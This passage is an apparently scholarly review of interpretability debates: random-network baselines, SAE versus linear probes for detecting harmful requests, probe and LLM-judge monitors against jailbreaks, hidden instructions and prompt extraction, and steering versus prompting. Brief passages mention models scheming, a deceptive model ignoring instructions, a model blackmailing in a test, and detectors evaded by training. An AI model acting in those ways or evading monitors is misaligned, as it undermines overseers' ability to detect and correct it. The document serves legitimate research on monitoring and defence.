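Critics can reply that people are bad at judging where a pattern came from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number. The paper runs a similar test on a version of the language model BERT with random weights. It compares the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each sentence is positive or negative. Some correlations look significant, and a probe predicts the sentiment better than chance.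 Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, since even a random network passes on information about the words it receives.

*The Dead Salmons* recommends comparing every result with one from a random network, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Olah and Jermyn could accept the control, because they already ask researchers to consider every possible source of a pattern. They would have to trust visual inspection less if random networks often produced patterns as orderly as the weights between curve detectors. But even a real pattern may be misinterpreted, because a network may have several separate pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, and researchers can then find incompatible explanations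 that fit equally well.

Interpretability has not moved far from this early stage. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still describes the mechanistic branch as "largely a qualitative science" and calls this natural because meaningful functions are hard to describe mathematically. The slow pace fits Olah and colleagues' comparison with microscopes, which they noted had little scientific use for about fifty years before Hooke published his drawings. However, the comparison can be used to excuse almost any delay. It would be more convincing if qualitative discoveries in interpretability regularly led to trusted measurements, as the discovery of cells did. Anthropic's use of SAE latents to search transcripts for worrying behaviour is a modest step in that direction.

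### No scoreboard for understanding

Zach Furman shares the critics' fear of self-deception. In his view, saliency maps, single-neuron studies, and SAEs each caused great excitement, then stalled when later researchers found that much of the insight was noise or held only in selected cases. He thinks such episodes can leave a field worse off, because people spend time disproving results instead of building on them. He called his own summary a bit harsh and still saw some promise in SAEs.

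Furman blames habits that researchers bring from mainstream machine learning. People who build image classifiers can work quickly with weak statistics, because a public benchmark will soon expose a bad idea. Interpretability has no such test of whether researchers understand a network, so the same habits leave mistakes undetected. As a warning, he cites a study in which researchers applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the 6502, a simple computer chip that engineers understand completely. The results looked plausible but did not explain how the chip works.

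Casper had called for benchmarks to fill this gap. Furman concludes that researchers have to design their own safeguards. He says that before publishing, they should ask where they might be fooling themselves and what test would reveal it. He suggests borrowing standards from mature sciences such as physics or neuroscience, but the tools that failed on the chip in his example came from neuroscience.

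One commenter proposed building a benchmark from networks with known mechanisms. Furman thought this was valuable but doubted that anyone could trust its scores as much as those of an ordinary benchmark, because forcing a network to learn a chosen algorithm may make it unrealistic. Another commenter argued that people can already predict what a network will do by running it. That works only for inputs someone can supply, so it can't reveal behavior that appears only when a model has an opportunity nobody can fake.

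A bigger problem for Furman is that researchers invented many of their own controls only after an illusion had spread, and Marks and his colleagues missed the simple word-deletion method that Hua later tried. An open contest lets outsiders catch mistakes the original researchers never considered. Furman could fairly call such a contest one more safeguard, since his argument only rules out relying on the score alone. He would have less reason to distrust contests if methods that did well on known mechanisms also proved right about ordinary networks, while critics would have to trust contests less if winning methods often gave explanations that later proved false.

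A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, makes a related complaint about baselines. Interpretability methods have extra overhead and must compete with methods that don't, so research survives by winning the comparison, whether or not it led to any understanding. The post predicts that a field that tries to reward both understanding and better scores will end up rewarding only the scores. Casper would reply that the overhead is real and that somebody has to bear it.

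### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, also wants regular feedback, but he wants it to measure understanding itself. His post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), written in a personal capacity, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares it to using a debugger, a program that shows what other software is doing as it runs. Programmers often discover several wrong assumptions at once when they use a debugger instead of printing a few values at a time and guessing the rest. Gao expects a similar benefit when a model's behaviour can't settle an important question, such as whether the model is scheming.

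Gao's other reason is that future AI may be very different from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. Gao compares working without that understanding to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away.

Gao suggests two kinds of measurement. To test explanations of features, researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from the explanations and check whether the model performs as well as before. To test a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests Gao and his colleagues can think of, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and make them stricter over time. Gao worries that few people will want to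 do this, because a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an earlier one.

To show progress, Gao compares recent work with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 for sentences about Mary and John. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 in total, even though it left out another major type of component. Gao's team trains new models with few connections, and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

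Gao's team also tests its circuits more strictly. A common way to check a circuit is to set everything outside it to its average value and see whether the behaviour persists. If researchers average over sentences from the task, the averages can carry information about the task, such as the fact that every sentence contains two names. The team averages over general training text instead, which removes this information.

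The comparison favours Gao's method, because his team built models to be easy to interpret, while Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small as it was. Gao admits this makes the two harder to compare, but guesses that his team could extend the approach to existing models. He also says that neurons chosen at random from the new models are much less clear than those in the circuits.

The most serious objection came from a commenter who thought the goal was impossible because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Gao could aim only for answers that are more reliable than those from simpler methods, but the commenter saw no reason to call that work ambitious instead of pragmatic. Even those answers are hard to get, because other parts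 of a network can compensate when researchers switch one part off. The commenter still liked most of the projects Gao described and thought many of them were more likely to apply to future systems.

Another commenter gave a reason to try anyway. If people use a detector to decide how to train a model, training may favour models that evade it over models that behave well, so simple methods may eventually stop helping. A deeper understanding might show researchers what went wrong and be harder to evade, but the commenter offered no experiment to support this.

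Gao's next milestone is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He expects it to teach researchers a lot about doing the same for GPT-2. If that happened, sceptics would have to take the goal more seriously. Their case would be stronger if the strict tests still gave zero after several more years, or if the approach kept working only on models designed for it.

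### Discoveries without a named use

The commenter on DeepMind's post who cited Newton and Darwin made a more general argument for long-term bets like Gao's. This is a good argument against requiring researchers to name an application for every project in advance, because that rule would have excluded some of the most important research in history.

But it doesn't show that research without a named application is a good bet, because people remember the successes. Newton also spent decades on alchemy, which led to no comparable discovery. In 1867 Lord Kelvin suggested that atoms were knotted rings in the ether, a substance that physicists then believed filled space. Several leading physicists worked on this elegant theory for about twenty years before giving it up, although it encouraged mathematicians to study knots.

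Even a complete list of breakthroughs wouldn't show whether undirected research is more productive than directed research, because it leaves out how much effort went into each. Suppose 30% of breakthroughs came from undirected research. If that research received 10% of the total effort, it was almost four times as productive as directed research. If it received 60%, it was less than a third as productive. A fair test would choose the projects before their outcomes were known and count the failures too. Neither the commenter nor Rohin Shah, who replied, gave such figures.

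Research with a low success rate could still be worthwhile, because one great discovery can make up for many failures. DeepMind's team replied that the hard part is recognising the great ideas, not sticking with them. Olah's early research shows how little evidence there can be to judge an idea by. In 2023 Olah wrote an essay on where the work might lead, partly because his team's focus on basic problems had left others unsure of its long-term plans.

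Another participant asked whether open-ended curiosity had also driven the progress in AI that created the danger. The commenter thought that early AI researchers had been trying to understand intelligence, and that deep learning researchers had put this aside in favour of metrics that were easier to read. He admitted that it's easy to find support for such a story in hindsight.

### Christopher Potts's reply to the sceptics

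In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford professor Christopher Potts (2025) also lists fields that people once dismissed, including number theory before modern encryption and neural networks themselves. The list contains only successes, so it has the same weakness as the appeal to Newton. His examples of interpretability improving models are a better argument.

In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method to visualize what an image network responds to, which helped them find one of the best classifiers of the time. Potts also says that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models. Casper had listed induction heads as a toy problem, so this suggests that studying a simple mechanism can have practical benefits. Potts adds that researchers studied how transformers keep track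 of word order, found the limits of the early method, and replaced it with others that helped models handle very long texts.

Casper could answer that Potts defines interpretability very broadly. Potts includes informal analysis based on intuition and trial and error, and by that definition almost any careful improvement to a network involves interpretability. His examples also don't show whether people would have found the same improvements without looking inside the networks. An improvement that makes a model more capable may do nothing for safety or even make the model more dangerous.

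On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. His example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had used a circuit or studied particular activations. Potts wrote that he would have been convinced of the safety case for interpretability if advanced methods had played a meaningful part, but that he still had no success story to point to. If he had to judge a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would fund interpretability for the time when that approach began to fail.

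Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year came closer to what he wanted, but it was one case, and a vector made from two short prompts was among the most effective tools. In November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues still found it unclear in *Understanding AI from the Inside* whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Training a model to do the interpreting

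*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025), written in response to both Nanda and Gao, looks for a position between them. It credits Nanda's approach with keeping research tied to real behaviour, but faults it for neglecting how networks build complicated computations out of simpler parts. Gao's approach does address those parts, but it seems indirect and perhaps impossible. The post proposes training an AI assistant to interpret networks. Researchers choose a task that should require knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention, and train the assistant on a large amount of data. They also design the assistant so that people can access what it has learned.

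*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an example, an assistant with two parts. The encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and the decoder receives only this list and predicts what the model will do. The researchers first train both parts on ordinary web text, then train the decoder to answer people's questions. Because the decoder gets all its information about the activations from the list, a person can inspect the concepts behind an answer.

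This gives researchers a score they can improve with more data and computing power, on a task that is at least partly about the network's internals. The post argues that the assistant will need to understand the network completely to do the task perfectly. Gao might object that only the assistant would then have this understanding, and people would just get its answers. The post suggests rewarding the assistant for how well people can answer questions with its help, which would at least make their understanding part of the goal.

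A good score could also be misleading. Activations contain a lot of information about the text a model has just read, so an assistant could predict much of the model's behaviour from the subject of the conversation without learning how the model works. Researchers could check this by giving another language model only the text and asking it to make the same predictions. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that tools describing activations in words can also make up thoughts the model never had, and that people can't trace which part of an activation led to a description.

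A commenter on the proposal recommended testing such assistants on prompts very different from their training data. If an assistant could still predict the effects of new interventions, and predict them better than a model that saw only the text, that would be good evidence for this approach. It would also weaken Furman's claim that there is no way to score understanding, if people could use the assistant's answers to make correct predictions of their own.

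## Whether sparse autoencoders detect concepts better than linear probes

Researchers can easily score how well a method detects a concept, although they still disagree about how to score an explanation. Many proposed safety uses of interpretability depend on detecting something in a model's activations, such as a harmful request or a lie. A linear probe can do this with little compute if it has labelled examples. In 2025, groups at Google DeepMind and MIT tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could do it better.

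### Why researchers expected SAEs to win

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn from its training examples. Noise appears only in those examples, not in new ones from the same source. A spurious correlation holds throughout one source of data but not elsewhere, as when every harmless example happens to be a question. The true signal holds in all sources. With enough data, a probe learns to ignore noise, so two well-trained probes should differ mainly on data from other sources, where the spurious correlations no longer hold.

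An ordinary linear probe is "dense", meaning that it gives a weight to every one of a layer's thousands of activations. It can therefore combine many faint accidental cues. A sparse SAE probe uses only a small set $I$ of $k$ latents:

$$s = \sum_{i \in I} w_i z_i, \qquad |I| = k.$$

Researchers usually choose the latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples. If an SAE has separate latents for concepts such as danger and violence, a few of them should be enough to recognise a harmful request, and a probe that uses only those few has little opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data. The DeepMind team expected dense probes to do at least as well on familiar data, but thought SAE probes might do better on new data.

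### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The team read activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a nine-billion-parameter Google model trained to follow instructions, because probes worked most reliably at that layer. The task was to detect whether a user wanted something harmful. A request counted as harmful even if the model refused it.

For training, the researchers combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. They altered some harmful requests to get around the model's safety training, and changed the task in others to something harmless while keeping the alarming look of the text. The out-of-distribution set came from other sources and used kinds of alteration that the probes had not seen. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

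They scored each probe by its AUROC (often shortened to AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt $x_+$ above a random harmless one $x_-$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(x_+) > s(x_-)\big).$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent could not properly separate even the training examples. With about 20 latents, an SAE probe fitted the training set and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

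They wondered whether their SAEs performed poorly because the training data was web-style text formatted as user prompts, with no conversations involving the model. They finetuned the SAEs on chat data and also trained new ones from scratch, and both approaches helped by about the same amount. Finetuning closed roughly half the gap to the dense probe, and the best single latent came close in some cases.

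Another experiment removed the limit on the number of latents by passing the activations through an SAE and training a dense probe on the reconstruction. On familiar data, this lowered the probe's AUC by less than 0.003. Out of distribution, it lowered the AUC by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with a finetuned one, so the probe misranked four or five more pairs in every hundred. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly out of distribution.

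The dense probe scored 0.999, so no method could have beaten it by a useful margin. The team had said beforehand that it would also be encouraged if an SAE came close while working differently, so the test could still have favored SAEs. But it can't show which method is better when dense probes perform poorly, as they do on some harm-detection tasks. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harm probes for four models scored 0.88 to 0.93 on the collection they were trained on. On prompts that other people had written using a different method, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, and a classifier that used only the words scored 0.64. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but were benign.

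Smith and colleagues suspect that a mixture of causes explains their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have missed or blurred the concepts involved. Accidental patterns may also have their own latents, in which case a sparse probe could rely on them as easily as on the true signal. The team was unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have won.

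### A hundred and thirteen datasets

SAEs could have done badly on one task by chance. At the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported results on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* For each dataset, a probe had to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had been on the front page, whether one statement followed from another, or whether an athlete played basketball. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers repeated the main ones on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents.

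They wanted to know what someone who already has good tools would gain from an SAE. Their imagined practitioner trains five standard kinds of classifier on the activations, including logistic regression, which is the usual linear probe. The practitioner keeps whichever does best on validation data, then measures it on test data. The researchers repeated this with SAE probes added to the set, and the benefit of the SAE is

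$$\Delta = \text{test}(\text{best of baselines and SAE probes}) - \text{test}(\text{best of baselines}),$$

where "best" means best on the validation data. The benefit is negative if an SAE probe wins the validation round and then does worse on the test. That happened slightly more than the reverse under ordinary conditions, with up to 1,024 balanced training examples. The procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell a little.

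The researchers had expected this and hoped SAEs would do better where it is hard to train a dense probe. They tried four difficult conditions:

- **scarce data**, with as few as two training examples;
- **unbalanced classes**, with positive examples making up anything from 5% to 95% of the data;
- **wrong labels**, with up to half of the training labels flipped;
- **changed data**, with eight test sets that had, for instance, been translated or had cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

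Adding SAE probes did not improve results on average when data were scarce or unbalanced. When labels were wrong or the data had changed, the validation data were no longer a reliable guide, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on changed data.

A latent for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English text but 0.64 in French text, because it responded only to the English words. Its label was accurate enough for English, but nobody could have predicted from it that the latent would fail in French. This failure is the reverse of the invented example of medical questions in Spanish, where the latent kept working and the probe lost accuracy.

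The researchers also tested whether irrelevant latents caused the SAE probes to score worse when the data changed. They used OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight latents by relevance to the task, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the out-of-distribution score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the probes had lost. Most of the loss seems to have come from relevant latents that did not generalise.

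### Why the verdict became more negative

Kantamneni and Engels had published findings a few months before the paper, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they called the new results "substantially more negative". They had hoped SAEs would beat the baselines, but promising results kept disappearing when they put more work into the baselines.

On some noisy datasets, SAEs had seemed to win when the researchers compared the best test scores. But adding a sixth method to five can only raise the best score or leave it unchanged, even if the new method is useless. When the researchers chose the method by its validation score, as a practitioner would have to, they could not reliably pick the one with the best test score.

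SAE probes also seemed to gain on the baselines when they used the whole prompt, but much of that gain disappeared once a baseline did too. The original SAE probes used only the last token and beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. An Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, but the baseline still used only one token. They then trained a dense attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. The Anthropic study's baseline had also used every token, but it took the maximum of each raw activation separately, which works poorly because a single raw activation usually has no clear meaning.

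The researchers also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Later designs had better reconstruction scores, but any improvement in probing was too small to distinguish from chance.

A commenter on the *Takeaways* post thought that even a perfect SAE might fail this test. The researchers used one layer for every task, and a model may represent the concept clearly only at another layer. Unlike a sparse probe, a dense probe can compensate by combining many weakly related features. The number of basic features in a complicated concept might also exceed the sparse probe's limit. Someone replied that the point about layers was fair but expected it to make little difference. Choosing the best of several layers for each method would settle that question. The paper acknowledges that even a probe using the model's true concepts might have only a mild advantage.

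### Finding flaws in datasets

SAEs were more useful for inspecting the data. Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts and found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have learned to treat questions as safe. The team removed such differences before the main experiment. This also helped the dense probe, so the final scores understate what the SAE contributed.

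Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries in two public datasets. In one, which labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent that responded to ungrammatical text often did not match the labels. Many of the mismatched sentences really were ungrammatical. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. In the other dataset, which contains human and AI-written text, a latent for full stops separated the two fairly well, because the AI text more often ended with a full stop and the human text with a space.

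Nanda suggested a simpler check. The researchers ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over millions of tokens of general text and looked at the tokens on which it was most active. For the dataset of human and AI text, these were mostly punctuation marks, which pointed to the same flaw. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences in the grammar dataset.

The simpler method reproduced these discoveries only after they had been made with the SAE. Kantamneni and Engels said the SAE was considerably easier to use, because a public website already had labels for its latents. They also expected their probe check to miss a flaw that was only the second or third most important cue, since a dense probe merges all its cues into one score. But the SAE labels can be misleading. One latent identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers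 and scientific authors". A fair test might be to give two groups the same few hours with an unfamiliar dataset, one with an SAE and one without, and count the real flaws each group finds.

### What the failures count against

DeepMind's team announced in March 2025 that it would deprioritise fundamental SAE research and planned to work instead on comparing models, model organisms of deception, and models that reason before they answer. It speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but still saw uses for them in debugging. It wanted people who continued the research to study why SAEs fell short on practical tasks instead of improving reconstruction scores.

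Marks objected to the inference in an exchange with Nanda. Nanda said that people had hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody was looking for, represent each one crisply, and eventually break down a model's activations completely. His team had tested the last two. Marks replied that even if an SAE satisfied both, its sparse probes might generalise no better than dense ones. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. He thought there had never been a strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task, and he was disappointed by how researchers chose their applications.

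His objection works well against the results with one latent or twenty, but it doesn't apply to the probes trained on SAE reconstructions, which could use everything the SAE had kept and still did worse on new data. Their result is direct evidence that the decomposition was incomplete. However, the loss was only 0.04 to 0.05 on one task, and researchers already knew that SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly.

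Nanda answered that he had changed course because of more than one experiment. Several attempts to use SAEs for useful tasks, including removing unwanted knowledge from models, had failed. Simpler techniques had also done better on AxBench, a benchmark of steering and detection methods. Researchers kept finding faults in SAEs, such as missing concepts and latents that fail to respond to text that fits their label. Most of the successes seemed niche or contrived to him. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should have been easier to find a task they were best at.

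How much several failures add up to depends on whether they have a common cause. Suppose a valuable kind of SAE would fail any one such test 60% of the time, and a useless kind 95% of the time. Starting from even odds, one failure lowers the probability that SAEs are valuable to 39%, and four independent failures lower it to about 14%:

$$\frac{0.6^4}{0.6^4 + 0.95^4} \approx 14\%.$$

If all four failures had the same cause, such as a poor set of SAEs, the figure would stay near 39%. The two probing studies were far from independent, since both relied mainly on DeepMind's SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. The failures in removing knowledge and in steering came from other kinds of experiment, so they add more evidence.

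Nanda also said that he would have been content if SAEs had come a close second, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concept. One commenter thought the SAE might not be at fault, because the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who wrote the labels. An SAE that captured the model's concept accurately would then do worse than a probe fitted to the labels. The commenter suggested testing both methods on how well they predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a better test of whether SAEs describe the model, but a company that wants to catch harmful requests needs a detector for its own definition of harm.

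Marks doesn't count a probe used only as a classifier as interpretability, so when one outperforms SAEs, he considers it a loss for the whole field. He treats the faults in datasets differently because people learned about them by examining what the probe responded to, so he credits another interpretability method instead of SAEs. He also considers it a fair test when a person reads the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use, as in his own SHIFT experiment. The sparse probes in these studies mostly used latents chosen by a formula.

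The two sides came closer when another participant described SAEs as a neat way to make partial sense of activations, similar to a program that sorts data into clusters. Marks said he had always used them this way. He acknowledged that many others had hoped for a complete and accurate catalogue of a model's concepts, and that they did have a lot to reconsider.

Peng, Movva and colleagues similarly argue in *Position*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that SAEs are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. This fits most of the 2025 evidence, but later comparisons on known concepts were less one-sided.

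### Cases where SAE probes did better

The clearest success for SAE probes comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) describes detectors that Goodfire developed with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the researchers trained the detectors on artificial messages, but the detectors had to work on real ones. The SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than dense probes did, including attention probes, and Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

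Goodfire did not expect this result and offers several explanations. The difference between artificial and real messages may be greater than the shifts tested in earlier studies. Its SAE had only eight times as many latents as the layer had activations, compared with 32 times in most earlier work, and a smaller SAE may split concepts into fewer narrow pieces. The detectors labelled individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Many messages were in Japanese, which the underlying model supports poorly, and on English text alone the SAE probes did not perform best.

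The real messages are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. A considerably smaller language model, finetuned for the task, was a stronger baseline than the dense probes. It matched the SAE probe at marking the exact extent of each item and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues for the SAE on the grounds that adding more detectors takes little extra compute once the first is running, but this is also true of dense probes.

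A larger public comparison had mixed results. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets to test detectors of malicious prompts. A dense probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996 when trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest, which is the usual practice. When Fomin instead left one whole dataset out of training at a time and tested on it, the dense probe's score fell to 0.912, and the SAE probe scored 0.838. On Gemma 3 27B, however, the SAE probe was more accurate than the dense probe, at 76.2% to 68.3%.

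Even the Llama result is closer than the overall scores suggest. The SAE probe was more accurate than the dense probe on nine of the 17 test sets, though often by very little. Its average accuracy was 7.3 points lower, but more than five of those points came from one large dataset of documents containing planted malicious instructions, on which the SAE probe got 26% right and the dense probe 63%. Because the ranking depends so much on one dataset, it may easily change with a different collection of test sets.

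Fomin also gives evidence against the original argument for SAEs. Accidental patterns clearly do have latents, so using few latents doesn't protect against them. Of the 50 latents that mattered most to the Llama probe, 28% owed much of their weight to a particular dataset, compared with 44% on Gemma. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy from the SAE latents and 89.1% from the raw activations. A person could still read the latents and remove the suspicious ones, but switching off the 14 that Fomin identified on Llama changed the score by only 0.1 points, because other latents compensated.

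In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (November 2026) looked at size as well as accuracy. They trained small networks to label each token of a response with one of seven business topics, using activations from ten layers of two Gemma 3 models. Networks that read raw activations were about as accurate as, or more accurate than, those that read SAE latents. On the larger model, one type of network scored 96.3% with raw activations and 96.4% with latents, and another scored 97.5% with raw activations and 95.5% with latents.

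The SAE detectors had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, while the raw detectors for the larger model had 7.6 to 20.7 million. The SAE detectors also need the part of the SAE that computes their latents, which adds 3.8 million. With that included, they are still smaller than the raw detectors, but by less than a third in two of the three designs. The researchers did not include a simple baseline that compresses the raw activations to the same width with a standard statistical method. They note that Goodfire itself advised in September 2026 against using an SAE when the concept is known in advance.

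### Probes and prompted language models as monitors

A company that wants to monitor its model can also have another language model read each conversation. Goodfire found that its SAE probe was 10 to 500 times cheaper than commercial language models that performed about as well. It also prompted Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose activations the probe reads, to do the same job. The prompted model scored 51% on a measure that combines missed items with false alarms, compared with 96% for the probe. This doesn't show that the activations contain knowledge the model couldn't express, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the prompted model was given none. The small finetuned model did about as well as the probe without anyone examining its activations.

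Fomin compared a dense probe with the same Llama model acting as a judge, and with LlamaGuard, a language model that Meta trained to moderate conversations. The table shows the share of each kind of attack that each method detected. The probe used a strict threshold to limit false alarms and had never trained on the dataset it was tested on.

| | Dense probe | Prompted Llama | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
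| Openly harmful requests | 64.7% | 85.8% | 97.4% |
| Attempts to get around safety training | 59.5% | 60.0% | 28.9% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 53.1% | 7.1% | 27.4% |
| Attacks through an agent's tools | 91.5% | 21.5% | not applicable |
| Attempts to extract hidden system information | 68.7% | 31.8% | 15.2% |
| Collections of mixed attacks | 74.9% | 73.8% | 38.8% |
| False alarms on benign prompts | 3.7% | 4.4% | 3.0% |

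The probe is far ahead of the judge on hidden instructions, attacks through tools and attempts to extract hidden information, but well behind on openly harmful requests. The judge's results also depend heavily on its prompt, so testing only one could make it look very poor or excellent. Across four prompts, the judge detected between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, and its false alarm rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. With the best prompt that was practical to deploy, it caught 46%, while the probe caught 68% at the same rate of false alarms.

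Google and Anthropic have settled on combining probes with language models. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes for Gemini use a tiny fraction of the compute that a prompted model does, tried eight alternative prompts for their language-model baseline and found no significant improvement. Their probes had trouble with long prompts, and a probe that averages its score over all tokens shows why. Suppose 20 tokens of an attack score 5 each, ordinary tokens score −1, and the alarm goes off above zero. The average is 2 in a prompt of 40 tokens, but about −0.99 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, so the probe misses the attack. Their best hand-designed probe instead averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is no longer strictly linear.

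Anthropic's system screens every exchange with a linear probe and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). On a fixed set of attacks, probes were about as good as small finetuned classifiers and added almost no computation. The two made partly different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% more computation. In 2025, Anthropic had found that a detector that added only one layer's worth of computation could slightly outperform a standalone classifier that added about 25%, but it warned that the result might change if attackers adapted to the detector.

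## Whether steering by internal features beats prompting

The simplest alternative to steering by internal features is prompting, or telling the model in words what to do. Unlike the probes that outperformed SAEs at detection, prompting doesn't require access to the model's activations.

### When prompting is a fair baseline

AI companies work hard to train their models to follow instructions, so most people try a written instruction first. In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu (2025) advises researchers to always start with one, and disputes the common claim that steering vectors are worth having because they use few resources. A 100-token instruction takes about 2.5% of the memory a model needs for a conversation of 4,096 tokens, and the share shrinks as the conversation gets longer. A steering vector takes about 0.02%, but someone has to make it and build it into the software that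 runs the model.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers trained the model to follow instructions. But someone who just wants the model to behave differently has no reason to give up that advantage, since the developer has already paid for the training.

Comparing steering with prompting is harder to defend when the model may not follow instructions. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* (2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that ignores an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Steering might still make the model behave well, because it changes the activations directly. The post also points out that the usual steering vectors need examples of bad behaviour, which are hard to get from a model that behaves well on almost every input. A more ordinary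 problem with prompting is that users can tell the model to ignore the developer's instructions.

An instruction can also change what the researcher is trying to measure. Anthropic wanted to know how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it didn't suspect it was being tested. Telling the model that a scenario is real might make it more suspicious, since real users rarely say so. If a researcher tells a model to act desperate and it then blackmails someone, it may only be following the instruction. Steering doesn't change the prompt, although it can disturb the activations in unintended ways.

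Neither problem arises in the best-known comparison of steering methods, which tests whether they can get a cooperative model to mention a harmless topic. This is a fair test of a tool for everyday control, but it is also a setting where prompting should work best.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods of steering and detection on the same concepts. The group was largely from Stanford and included Potts, Christopher Manning and Dan Jurafsky, who are best known for academic research on language. Alignment researchers soon took up the result, and Nanda cited it as one reason for putting less work into SAEs.

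The concepts came from the website Neuronpedia's automatic labels for latents in the SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemma 2 models. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the two-billion-parameter model and two in the nine-billion-parameter model. For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that answered an ordinary request while including the concept. The supervised methods learned from these responses and from examples without the concept.

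This gave the SAEs an advantage, because every concept on the list had its own latent. But it also meant that if a label described its latent badly, the SAE would steer towards the wrong concept, while a supervised method would learn the concept as the label described it.

For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept in its answers. Wu and colleagues also tested fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights, and with LoReFT, which trains a small edit to its activations. Their new method, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. They also tested difference-in-means vectors and SAE latents, choosing each latent either by its label or by how well it detected the concept in the labelled examples.

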